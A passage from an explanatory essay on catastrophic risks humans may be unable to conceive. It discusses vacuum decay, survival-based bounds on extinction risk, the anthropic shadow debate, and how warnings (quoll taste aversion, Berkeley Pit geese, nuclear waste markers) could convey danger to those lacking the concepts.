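Because *B* is in the exponent, small changes in the physics affect the result enormously. Doubling *σ* multiplies *B* by sixteen, so a universe that should have decayed long ago could instead outlast every star.

Once a bubble has appeared, its radius *r* grows with time *t* according to

*r*² = *R*₀² + *c*²*t*²,

where *c* is the speed of light. By the time it is ten times its original size, its wall is moving at 99.5% of the speed of light, and it keeps accelerating.

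The same equation determines how much warning anyone could have. The first light from the bubble reaches an observer at a distance *L* from the centre after a time (*L* − *R*₀)/*c*, and the wall arrives after √(*L*² − *R*₀²)/*c*. The difference is always less than *R*₀/*c*, the time light takes to travel the bubble's original radius, even if the bubble formed in another galaxy. Coleman expected *R*₀ to be about the size of a proton, give or take a few powers of ten, so the warning would last far less than a trillionth of a second.

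Even a superintelligence with perfect instruments therefore could not see the bubble in time to do anything. It could know about the bubble only by having the right theory beforehand.

Coleman and De Luccia (1980), in *Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay*, called vacuum decay "the ultimate ecological catastrophe". The new vacuum would have different constants of nature, so neither life nor chemistry as we know it could exist there. They had taken some comfort from the thought that the new vacuum might one day contain other things "capable of knowing joy". But when they included gravity in their calculations, they found that the inside of the bubble of new vacuum would collapse within microseconds.

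People lacked only a theory in this case. In 1928, physicists first used quantum tunnelling, the process that lets the vacuum escape from its valley, to explain radioactivity. They didn't apply it to the vacuum itself until the 1970s. They had to wait until 2012 for experiments to find the Higgs boson, whose mass they needed in order to calculate whether our vacuum might be false.

Whether our vacuum is stable is still uncertain. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) reports that if present theory is correct up to extremely high energies, the vacuum could be metastable, meaning that it will eventually decay but should last far longer than the present age of the universe. It would be completely stable only if the top quark, the heaviest known particle, had a mass below about 171.5 GeV (a unit that particle physicists use for mass). *Constraining the real singlet extension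 of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured value as 172.4 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.7 GeV. So the fate of the vacuum may depend on a difference of half a percent in the mass of one particle, and even a superintelligence that understood the theory perfectly would need to have that mass measured. Undiscovered particles could also change the conclusion altogether.

### Dangers that experience can rule out

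Knowing about vacuum decay matters a great deal if people could cause it, though it is of no practical use against a bubble that appears by itself, because nobody could stop one. Hut, in *Vacuum Stability*, recalls how he and Martin Rees asked in 1983 whether a future particle accelerator might trigger vacuum decay. They looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally, instead of trying to work out the true vacuum.

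Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, sometimes collide with one another. Hut and Rees estimated that about 100,000 of the most energetic collisions had taken place in the region from which a bubble could have reached us by now. These collisions had several million times the energy of those in the Large Hadron Collider, yet no bubble has reached us. In 1984, Hut extended the argument to collisions between heavy atomic nuclei. Physicists later used both results when they reviewed disaster scenarios for a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

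This also applies to Torres's collider, whose danger only Theory Z would reveal. If smashing particles together at high energy were enough to cause the disaster, cosmic rays would already have caused it, whatever the details of Theory Z. People can therefore rule out some dangers they cannot conceive if they know that nature has often created the same conditions without disaster.

The method works only if the conditions are the same, and a collider does not copy cosmic rays in every detail. Survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to report a failure.

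Nielsen also points out that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that chance has produced almost none of them. This is a reply to the argument, sometimes made, that if water could take a form that froze all other water on contact, like the fictional ice-nine in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, chance would have produced it by now. If a dangerous arrangement had 100 parts, each of which could take ten forms, it would be one of 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities. If 10³⁰ new ones had occurred every second since the Earth formed, the total would be about 10⁴⁷, or one in every 10⁵³. Someone who understood water well could search much more efficiently than chance.

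Experience protects us well against simple, violent events, but very little against intricate things that only an intelligent designer would make, such as mirror bacteria. We can infer little about what mirror bacteria would do from billions of years without them.

### What a human list can contain

Dangers that no one has thought of appear to be common. A careful person who tried to list every threat to humanity in 1900 would have left out nuclear war, gamma-ray bursts, vacuum decay and mirror bacteria, and might have dismissed asteroids. Our own list is probably incomplete too.

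But of the natural and technological events described here, only asteroid impacts are known to have killed on a global scale. The atmosphere cannot burn in the way Teller feared, the vacuum may be stable, and nobody has made mirror bacteria. Castle Bravo was a disaster for people on nearby islands, but it never threatened humanity. These cases are better evidence that people overlook possibilities than that those possibilities usually turn out to be deadly.

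No one can give an example of a danger that humans are unable to conceive, because describing it would show that humans can conceive it. Nielsen (2024) makes a similar point about the risks from superintelligence in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* If we can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, discovering it does not take a superhuman mind.

A danger that humans could never understand would appear in the history books, even as an unsolved case, only if it left a trace that people could measure. Astronomers once knew gamma-ray bursts only as such a trace. From 1973 to 1997, they could measure the bursts reliably but had no agreed explanation, and by the mid-1990s they had published more than a hundred theories. In 1990, nobody could have said whether humans would find the explanation within a few years or never be able to understand it. Astronomers turned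 out to need a satellite that could locate a burst quickly enough for telescopes to look at the right part of the sky.

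## How much unseen danger the evidence allows

In the 2016 essay, Torres concludes that the possibility of inconceivable dangers should lead us to "boost" our estimates of the probability of annihilation, "whatever they happen to be". The reasoning combines cognitive closure with an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can collect evidence. Torres argues that the long survival of humans and their ancestors does not show that dangers beyond our understanding are rare. All observers find a record of survival behind them, however common disasters are, so for some kinds of annihilation, Torres writes, the record "provides no useful information" about the future.

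A natural danger could wipe out a species whether or not the species could understand it. So if a species' record of survival is evidence about natural extinction risk, it limits the risk from inconceivable natural dangers as well as familiar ones.

### What survival can rule out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how much the record would tell us if we took it at face value. Suppose that humanity faces the same small risk of extinction *r* every year. The chance of surviving *T* years is then about

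e^(−*rT*).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, *rT* would be 200,000 ÷ 14,000, or about 14.3, and e^(−14.3) is about 0.0000006, so humans would have had roughly one chance in 1.6 million of lasting this long. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Longer survival records give lower limits on the yearly risk.

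| Starting point | Years of survival | Risk almost certainly below | Risk probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year |
| Human fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 a year | 1 in 137,000 a year |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 a year | 1 in 870,000 a year |

Over a century, a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year adds up to about 0.1%.

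The calculation gives the chance that we would have survived this long if the risk were high, which is different from the chance that the risk is high. Someone could have other reasons to expect a high risk, but our survival is strong enough evidence to outweigh most of them. If someone initially thought a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 was a thousand times more likely than a negligible one, learning that humans have survived for 200,000 years should lead them to think it about 1,600 times less likely than a negligible one.

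This calculation does not require identifying a particular danger. If some natural process that only Theory Z could reveal had been killing species like ours every few thousand years, we would almost certainly not be here, since our ancestors' ignorance of it would not have protected them. Adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars cannot give the same assurance, because the list may be incomplete.

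Torres's chipmunk example is also less worrying than it seems. Other mammals don't know about dangers such as supernovae, yet a typical mammal species has a yearly extinction risk of only about 1 in 560,000, according to one of the higher estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite. An animal that cannot conceive of a danger cannot prepare for it, but its ignorance doesn't make the danger more frequent. A species may therefore be fairly safe from extinction even if it is unaware of many of the possible causes.

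The limit applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. If the risk has varied, the same method limits its average over the whole period. Suppose a new natural danger appeared a hundred years ago and has carried a 1% risk of extinction every year since. We would have had a 37% chance of surviving so far, and the danger would raise the average annual risk over 200,000 years by only 1 in 200,000. We could not rule it out from the record, but it would be a coincidence for such a danger to have begun in the last 0.05% of our history.

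Human activity could make a natural danger worse without any coincidence. Modern travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government could mistake a small asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that humanity's survival record still helps us judge such cases. Anyone who claims that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing extinction must also believe that modern conditions have raised that risk at least 14-fold.

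The record of human survival also covers only extinction. Early humans had no cities or science to lose, so they could have survived several natural events that would permanently end civilisation today but leave some people alive.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

Torres's reply relies on a problem that *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes with a simple model. Suppose each of a thousand Earth-like planets has a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in a given period, and an eruption leaves survivors only one time in ten. Five hundred planets have no eruption, and fifty of the other five hundred have survivors. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only fifty, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. Survivors who used this figure as the chance of an eruption would put it at 9% when it was really 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

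The error is larger for deadlier events. If an eruption always killed everyone, no observer would ever find one in their planet's past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates for such events that are based on history. They therefore are not reassured by Hut and Rees's observation that cosmic rays have never set off vacuum decay. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of the possible past that observers could not have lived to see.

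They think the anthropic shadow matters most when we use traces on Earth to estimate how often a danger occurs. Astronomers can work out the risk from passing stars or black holes by surveying our part of the galaxy, and that evidence does not depend on our having survived.

They also looked for a sign of the shadow in a chart of known craters by size and age, which showed no large, recent craters. But large impacts are rare and the recent past is short, so there might well be none even without a selection effect. A reader who replotted the data in the forum discussion *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* found even less evidence of a shadow, because the new plot included one large, recent impact.

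Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. Suppose that geologists examine *n* periods of the Earth's history and find *k* eruptions, none of which ended life. If *p* is the chance of an eruption in each period and *q* is the chance that life survives one, the probability of this history is

[*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) · *q*^*k*.

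The chance of surviving affects only the last factor, *q*^*k*, which does not contain *p*. So the value of *p* that makes the history most likely is *k*/*n*, the observed frequency, however deadly eruptions are. With ten eruptions in 110 periods, the best estimate is one in eleven. If *p* were one half, this history would be more than a billion billion times less likely. Ćirković and colleagues give an equivalent expression when they extend their model to a series of disasters, but do not draw this conclusion from it.

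The arithmetic in the thousand-planet example is still correct. On a planet where the chance of an eruption in each period is 50%, people who survived 110 periods would typically find about ten eruptions in the record. But the chance of surviving that long there is about 3 in 10²⁹, compared with about 1 in 12,000 on a planet where the chance of an eruption in each period is one in eleven. A survivor who finds ten eruptions should therefore conclude that she lives on the safer kind of planet. Thomas thinks that believers in the shadow overlook this because they take survival for granted and consider only the eruption record.

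A common comparison makes the anthropic shadow seem more plausible than it is. A woman who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones, and people supposedly learn nothing about deadly events from finding none in their past. Thomas replies that the holes themselves can be evidence. If she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, our existence this late in the Earth's history is evidence that deadly events are not common, because it would be very unlikely if they were.

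Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, who has studied the Earth's whole history. Her life never depended on what happened here, so she can treat our long survival as evidence that the Earth is fairly safe. A human called Jack knows everything she knows about the Earth. The only difference that might matter is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, but this has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. So if Jill can infer from our survival that the Earth is fairly safe, Jack can too.

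This reasoning depends on the principle that people should match their confidence in an event to its known chance, even when the event affects how many observers will ever exist. Some philosophers reject this principle, and some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world imply that it is wrong. But those theories would also change how people should reason about an ordinary coin if enough lives depended on how it landed, and Thomas thinks it would be strange for everyday judgements of chance to depend on that.

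Less formal work has reached similar conclusions. *Anthropically Blind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a series of accidents at the Large Hadron Collider. A believer in the shadow might take repeated breakdowns as a sign that the machine is deadly and that people survive only where it failed to start. The post favours ordinary updating on evidence. If the machine is equally likely to break down whether or not it is deadly, the breakdowns are not evidence either way. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also opposes correcting for the effect, but calls its conclusion "extremely uncertain". Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, objects more broadly that selection problems arise for any set of things, and that treating them as special to observers bypasses established methods in probability.

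Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled the selection effect and found that it usually makes little difference. They supposed that humans must develop something further, such as writing or science, before they can study their own past. If this happened by chance at a constant rate, the limit of 1 in 14,000 would rise by a factor of at most about 1.2, however slow the development usually was. This is because if extinction normally came within a thousand years, most of the few species that developed science would have done so within about that time and would look back on a much shorter past than ours.

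The limit fails only if early science is almost impossible, for example if it always takes exactly 200,000 years. Then anyone able to ask about the risk would have 200,000 years of survival behind them, however high the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing of these advances seems to have varied a lot.

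Thomas thinks even this small correction is a mistake. We know that humans have lasted 200,000 years and have developed science by now. The probability of both is the probability of surviving that long, multiplied by the probability that a species that old has science. The second probability does not depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels out when we compare high and low rates, even if science always takes exactly 200,000 years. On this view, the original limit needs no correction.

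Torres's claim that our survival is no evidence of how much danger we face depends on either a principle that Thomas gives good reasons to reject or a very rigid timetable for science. The fossil record of other species also counts against it, since nearly all of them could have died out without preventing us from existing.

### The date of the Earth's formation

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) accepted that observers cannot learn from their own survival, so they looked for evidence without that problem. For many dangers, they could use other planets. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and we would be here to notice if one had, unless its destruction had also destroyed us.

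This doesn't work for vacuum decay, which would reach us almost as soon as we could see it. For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which habitable planets would form at time *t* if nothing destroyed them, and let *τ* be the average time before a catastrophe sterilises a given region of space. The planets on which observers find themselves should then have formation dates in proportion to

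*f*(*t*) · e^(−*t*/*τ*).

If *τ* were one billion years, the exponential factor would favour a planet that formed five billion years after the Big Bang over one that formed as late as ours by about 60 to 1. Nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, and we would be a rare exception. Using estimates of how fast habitable planets have formed, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that *τ* is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and more than 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence. The 99.9% limit, rounded, is less than one such catastrophe per billion years.

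In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that most catastrophes can harm only a planet that already exists. An asteroid that passed through our region of space before the Earth formed did nothing to stop the Earth from forming. If planets face the same risk each year after they form, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so we cannot infer the risk from the Earth's age. The factor e^(−*t*/*τ*) is correct only for a catastrophe that would also have prevented the planet from forming.

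Vacuum decay seems to be such a catastrophe, since no planet could later form inside the bubble. The argument therefore probably works for vacuum decay, where it was most needed, but not for inconceivable dangers in general. Nobody could tell whether a danger revealed only by Theory Z would behave like vacuum decay or like an asteroid.

Tegmark and Bostrom also used their result to estimate the risk from particle accelerators. Assuming that nature triggers any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, they put this risk below 1 in 10¹² a year and called it "reassuringly small". Kent replied that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, nature might trigger it only ten times as often. He also questioned whether even a risk of 1 in 10¹² a year is reassuring, since the disaster would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations.

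Their method, like the survival bound, assumes a fairly constant rate of disasters. It also covers only disasters that permanently sterilise a planet and would be as frequent without humans. Thomas considers the method unnecessary, because a universe in which our region typically decayed within 4.5 billion years would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting the full 13.7 billion. By this simpler argument, survival gives a stronger limit than the Earth's formation date.

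### Dangers with a short record

None of this evidence covers new dangers that people create. In the 2015 essay, Torres argues that a book on existential risks written in 2100 might list completely different risks from today's, because of technologies nobody has thought of yet. Inventors may also fail to foresee their inventions' side effects, as happened with the car, and Torres expects these effects to become more destructive as technology becomes more powerful.

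Under the formula for survival, a short record is weak evidence that a risk is low. Two hundred thousand years without extinction make a risk above 1 in 87,000 a year unlikely. By the same standard, the 81 years since the first nuclear explosion make only a risk above about 1 in 35 a year unlikely. The limit is about 1 in 5 a year for a technology that is ten years old, and a technology that nobody has invented has no record from which to calculate a limit.

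Researchers therefore have to use judgement to estimate the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* gives "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation in the next hundred years. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, who also worked on the survival bound, gives unforeseen human-made dangers about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, and all natural dangers together about 1 in 10,000.

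Ord's figure for unforeseen dangers is more than thirty times the foundation's. He intends his numbers only as rough guides, and no observation could have shown which figure was closer to the truth. Neither figure separates dangers that humans could conceive of from those they never could, so neither measures the risk from the second kind alone.

A danger that nobody foresees in 2020 may also become obvious by 2060, in time for people to prevent it. An estimate for the whole century includes many dangers that people will recognize long before any harm occurs. The warning about mirror bacteria may have come early enough for people to prevent a disaster.

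In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger forecasting exercise with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, but did not ask them separately about unforeseen dangers. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The superforecasters' median figures for AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and natural causes add up to only about half of that 1%. The other half cannot be read as their estimate for everything else, because different people gave the median answer to each question, so the medians need not add up to the median for the total risk.

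### Leaving room for something else

Such estimates give a probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the possibilities we have listed". The philosopher Abner Shimony used the idea in 1970 to explain how scientists can assign probabilities to theories when the true theory may be one that nobody has proposed. People find it harder to update the catch-all's probability when new evidence arrives than to assign one in the first place.

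A doctor might give three possible illnesses probabilities of 60%, 25% and 10%, and leave 5% for something else. A blood test then produces a strange result, which the three illnesses would cause 1%, 2% and 1% of the time. To update correctly, she also needs to know how often "something else" would cause it. If the rate is 20%, the probability of "something else" rises from 5% to about 45%. If the rate is 1%, the probability falls to 4%. But she can hardly know that rate when she has no idea what the other illness is.

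The survival record is unusual in avoiding this difficulty. A given yearly risk implies the same chance of survival whatever the danger is, so we can update the natural part of the catch-all without knowing what is in it. For human-made dangers, we mostly face the same difficulty as the doctor.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for what to do when somebody thinks of a new possibility. They call it reverse Bayesianism. If *A* and *B* are events that a person already knew about, *P* is her old probability and *P*′ is her new one, then

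*P*′(*A*) / *P*′(*B*) = *P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*).

She makes room for the new possibility by shrinking the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. The rule has a different effect on someone who has already reserved some probability for surprises. Suppose, using invented figures, Anna and Ben are estimating the danger over the next century. Anna counts only nuclear war and pandemics. Ben gives them the same figures but also reserves 4% for dangers he hasn't thought of. When they learn about mirror bacteria, both give them 1%.

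| | Anna before | Anna after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 3.96% | 4% | 4% |
| Pandemic | 2% | 1.98% | 2% | 2% |
| Mirror bacteria | not considered | 1% | not considered | 1% |
| Something else | not considered | not considered | 4% | 3% |
| Total danger | 6% | 6.94% | 10% | 10% |
| No catastrophe | 94% | 93.06% | 90% | 90% |

Anna's total goes up, but Ben's stays the same because he only moves part of his "something else" catch-all to a named risk. If mirror bacteria made him realise how many surprises biology could hold, he could reasonably raise the catch-all back to 4%, and his total would rise to 11%. If they came from the only field he had been worried about, he might lower the catch-all further.

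The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new possibility should sometimes change the relative probabilities of those already known. In their example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she said she would be working late, and he becomes convinced that she and the friend are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he had not considered. This makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although he already knew of both possibilities. New ideas about danger can work the same way. When scientists realised in the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide, they had reason to raise the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction relative to other known dangers.

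In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson add that people can apparently learn which situations are likely to surprise them. Someone running an experiment under unprecedented conditions should leave more room for the unexpected than someone repeating a familiar one. The probability given to a catch-all can therefore vary with the situation.

In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni asks whether people can plan for the far future at all when they are unaware of most of what might happen. He argues that we cannot assume the unknown good and bad effects of our actions cancel out, or justify any precise estimate of their balance, so he thinks we should often use a range of values. For unseen dangers, this would mean giving the catch-all a range, which might be wide enough to include both the Global Challenges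 Foundation's 0.1% and Ord's 1 in 30.

### Whether to raise the estimate

Torres tells people to raise their estimates, whatever they are. Taken literally, this advice never stops applying, because someone who raises her estimate from 5% to 7% must then raise the 7%. It is more sensible to read it as telling people to raise their estimates once, if they have not yet allowed for dangers beyond their understanding. On that reading, whether the advice applies to someone depends on how they reached their estimate.

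For someone like Anna, who adds up the dangers on a list, Torres is right about the direction. If *L* is the chance of a catastrophe from the listed dangers and *U* is the chance of one from everything else, and the two are independent, the total is

1 − (1 − *L*)(1 − *U*),

which is greater than *L* whenever *L* is less than 1 and *U* is greater than zero. Someone like Ben has already included *U*. When he reads that part of it may be beyond human understanding, he learns how the catch-all might divide, but not that it is larger. He should raise it only if closure gives him a reason to expect more danger than he had allowed for, and for natural dangers the survival record limits how much more he can reasonably expect.

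Unknown facts can also protect us. In 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to make the materials for Szilard's chain reaction, so a reasonable person could have overestimated the danger. Suppose we estimate from everything we know that a listed danger has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but an undiscovered fact makes the real chance 3%. Even if unlisted dangers add 1%, the total is only about 4%.

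Torres's point still partly holds. A careful estimate of a known danger should already allow for undiscovered facts that could make it better or worse. But a danger missing from the list can only add to the total, so people who estimate each listed danger well and stop there will underestimate the total on average. Many people are not that careful, though, and someone who exaggerates the familiar dangers may overestimate the total even while leaving out the unfamiliar ones.

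How much unseen dangers raise the estimated risk matters more than the fact that they raise it. Humanity's survival record suggests that unseen natural dangers add at most about a 0.1% chance of extinction per century, even if every natural danger is inconceivable. Torres's universe "teeming with highly probable" hazards does not fit that record, unless the hazards began very recently or need human activity to trigger them.

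Most of the unseen danger that the evidence allows would therefore come from human activity, where closure probably matters less. People need some concept of how a weapon works to design it, so a new weapon they design themselves cannot be completely beyond their understanding, but an accident can be. The physicists in Torres's collider example understand their machine and the experiment they plan to run, but they cannot conceive of one of the experiment's effects.

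## What a warning can convey to people who lack the concept

Suppose a superintelligence has Theory Z and has worked out that the experiment planned for Torres's collider would kill everyone. It has to warn physicists who cannot form concepts A, B and C. Torres thought that even a perfect explanation would leave them baffled, but a warning can contain things other than an explanation. In one of the memoirs Conitzer imagines, the humans who serve the ants are allowed to inform them but not to act. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants.

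### Four levels of content

The machine could tell the physicists not to run the experiment. They could obey at once, because they know which experiment it means and how to cancel it. But they would not know whether the instruction also covered a smaller collider in another country, or the same experiment with lead nuclei instead of protons, so they would have to ask the machine about each new case.

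Instead, the machine could name a place and time to avoid or, more generally, a set of conditions that people can check, such as any collision above a certain energy. People could then apply the rule themselves, even to colliders that nobody has built yet. What they lose is precision. Let *X* be the situations in which the disaster would happen, and *W* the situations that the warning rules out, described in terms that people can measure. The warning protects them fully only if *W* contains all of *X*, and it costs them everything in

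*W* \ *X*,

the harmless situations that they avoid for nothing. If the danger depended mostly on energy, this cost would be small. If it depended on concept A and had no connection with anything physicists measure, the only safe *W* might include every collider experiment in the world.

An analogy with a known danger would give people some idea of the threat. If the machine compared the effect to vacuum decay, they would know that it starts small, spreads and never stops, so they would not waste time on evacuation plans. But analogies also have false implications, and people who lack the concept cannot tell which ones are false. Coleman compared vacuum decay itself to a boiling liquid. Somebody who knew only that comparison might try to prevent the decay by cooling things down, although the process Coleman calculated happens even at absolute zero.

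The full theory would let people work out for themselves which experiments were safe and what else might protect them. Torres's Theory Z rules this out, but a machine might have a theory that people could use for calculations without understanding, as many physicists feel they do with quantum mechanics. Those calculations would be enough to find *X*. If people could not even calculate with the theory, they could only store the text.

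### Teaching quolls to avoid toads

The northern quoll is a cat-sized Australian marsupial that eats insects, lizards and frogs. In 1935, people introduced the cane toad to Queensland, and it has since spread across the north of the country. The toad's poison is very different from anything in native frogs. A quoll that bites a large toad usually dies before it can learn to avoid them.

*Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator* (O'Donnell, Webb and Shine, 2010) reports a way to teach quolls to avoid toads before they meet them in the wild. The researchers gave each of 31 young quolls a dead toad too small to kill it, laced with a chemical that causes nausea. When they later offered some of these quolls a small live toad, nearly all refused it. They then put radio collars on the trained quolls and 31 untrained ones, released them where toads lived, and estimated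 each group's daily chance of survival.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 94% | 84% |
| Males | 88% | 58% |

These figures underestimate survival because quolls that left the area count as lost, but the difference between the groups is large. Five of the 17 untrained males died soon after release when they attacked large toads.

The quolls learned something false about toads, but it led them to avoid toads. Their nausea came from the added chemical, whereas real toad poison can stop the heart. Two of the trained males still attacked large toads and died. The dose may have been too weak, or the size, sound and movement of a large toad may have outweighed what they had learned from a tiny dead one. An animal that understood the poison would have feared a large toad more than a small one.

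Later results were mixed. Cremona, Spencer and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the last supper*, found that trained females released in Kakadu National Park had children and grandchildren that survived among the toads. In 2016, another team released 22 trained and seven untrained quolls in the park. According to Jolly and colleagues (2018), in *Out of the frying pan*, toads killed almost all the untrained quolls within three days. The trained ones lived longer, and some mated, but dingoes killed many of them. According to Kakadu National Park's *Expansion of the 'Toad Smart' Quolls Project*, three trained quolls were still alive at the site after three weeks. The park released nine more trained quolls in 2017, lost five to toads, and stopped releases until somebody could improve the method.

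Researchers also tried to train wild quolls before the toads arrived, by leaving out sausages made of toad meat and the nausea-inducing chemical. Australian Wildlife Conservancy, which took part, estimated that about 60% of the quolls in a population ate the sausages and that 40% to 70% of those refused a second one. By that estimate, only 24% to 42% of all the quolls had learned to avoid the sausages. *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo, Kelly and colleagues) concluded that the training had failed to protect the populations. Training worked better on wild crocodiles. *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which researchers put out 2,395 toad baits in four river gorges. The crocodiles soon left the baits alone but still ate chicken.

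The nausea taught quolls to avoid one kind of food but could not protect them from dingoes. The Kakadu quolls' separate training about predators worked much less well.

### Geese on an acid lake

The Berkeley Pit is a former copper mine in Butte, Montana, filled with about 190 billion litres of acidic water and dissolved metals. A migrating snow goose cannot tell it from an ordinary lake. In 1995, people collected the carcasses of 342 snow geese there. Mine staff have since scared birds away with boats, spotlights, gunshots, fireworks and electronic noises, according to Montana Resources' *Statement on Berkeley Pit waterfowl mitigation* (2016).

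This amounts to telling the geese to leave. It normally works, because a goose can land on a different lake without knowing what was wrong with this one. A manager at the mine told Montana Public Radio (2016) that the plan had been very effective until 28 November 2016. That night, tens of thousands of geese that were migrating later than usual got caught in a snowstorm and landed on the pit. By morning the staff had driven off about 90% of them, Smithsonian Magazine reported, but at least 3,000 died. The US Fish and Wildlife Service found that something corrosive had severely damaged their internal tissues, according to the Flathead Beacon.

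The Los Angeles Times article *Why are thousands of geese dying in a toxic pit in Montana?* (2016) gives two reasons why noise may fail to keep birds away. Animals get used to it, and birds already on the water attract more. The geese needed shelter from a storm and saw thousands of other geese that looked comfortable on the water, while their only reason to stay away was some unpleasant bangs. An instruction without an explanation gives those who receive it nothing to weigh against their reasons for ignoring it. People would be in a similar position if a machine told them to give up a valuable experiment and they saw a rival laboratory run something like it without harm.

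The mine later adopted an early-warning system, a handheld laser and a machine that blows air at 200 miles per hour. Audubon describes a November when tens of thousands of geese flew over Butte and staff scared off 600 without any deaths. The staff had improved the signal and its timing, but the geese understood the danger no better than before.

### A message for 10,000 years

People have also designed a warning for other people who might not have the concepts to understand it. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, about 650 metres below the desert in New Mexico, stores radioactive waste from making nuclear weapons. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, presents ideas from two teams of specialists, including linguists, anthropologists and astronomers.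 The markers had to keep people from drilling into the waste for 10,000 years, and the teams could not assume that those people would share any language or science with us.

*Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* grades warning messages for a buried nuclear waste site by how much the reader must understand. The simplest message conveys only that people made something here, and the next adds that it is dangerous. A longer text explains what lies below and why nobody should dig or drill, and the most detailed records include maps, tables and diagrams. A reader who cannot follow one message can still use a simpler one. A superintelligence could likewise give its warning at every level at once.

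One team wanted the site itself to convey danger without words, for example through a field of enormous stone thorns. It expressed the feeling it hoped to produce in sentences such as "This place is not a place of honor". It rejected simple keep-out signs with frightening figures because museums are full of such figures from tombs that robbers entered anyway, taking the guardians as a sign of treasure. The team preferred faces that showed horror and sickness, which suggest a danger to the visitor rather than a wish to protect something valuable.

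People given an instruction without a reason may invent one. Physicists who hear only "stop" might suspect that the machine wants to keep a discovery from them. Even a crude warning that they are in danger would help.

Nobody knows whether the markers would work, and the plan is to build them only after the site closes. They also address an easier problem than Torres's, because a future society that had forgotten about radioactivity could learn about it again and then use the detailed messages.

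### New words for machine concepts

People might learn some of a machine's concepts if they had words for them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that humans and AI systems divide up the world differently, so each side needs new words for the other's concepts. They think familiar words encourage a false sense of understanding. For example, researchers who find something in a network that roughly tracks whether a text is positive and call it "sentiment" will tend to assume it matches the human idea.

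Their method adds one word to a language model, which stores every word as a list of numbers. The researchers leave the rest of the model alone and adjust only the new word's numbers, *e*, to minimise

E[*L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻)],

where *x* is a request containing the word, *y*⁺ is an answer that fits the intended meaning, *y*⁻ is one that does not, and *L* is a penalty that falls as the model comes to favour *y*⁺. The word comes to mean whatever separates the good examples from the bad ones. When nobody uses it, the model behaves exactly as before.

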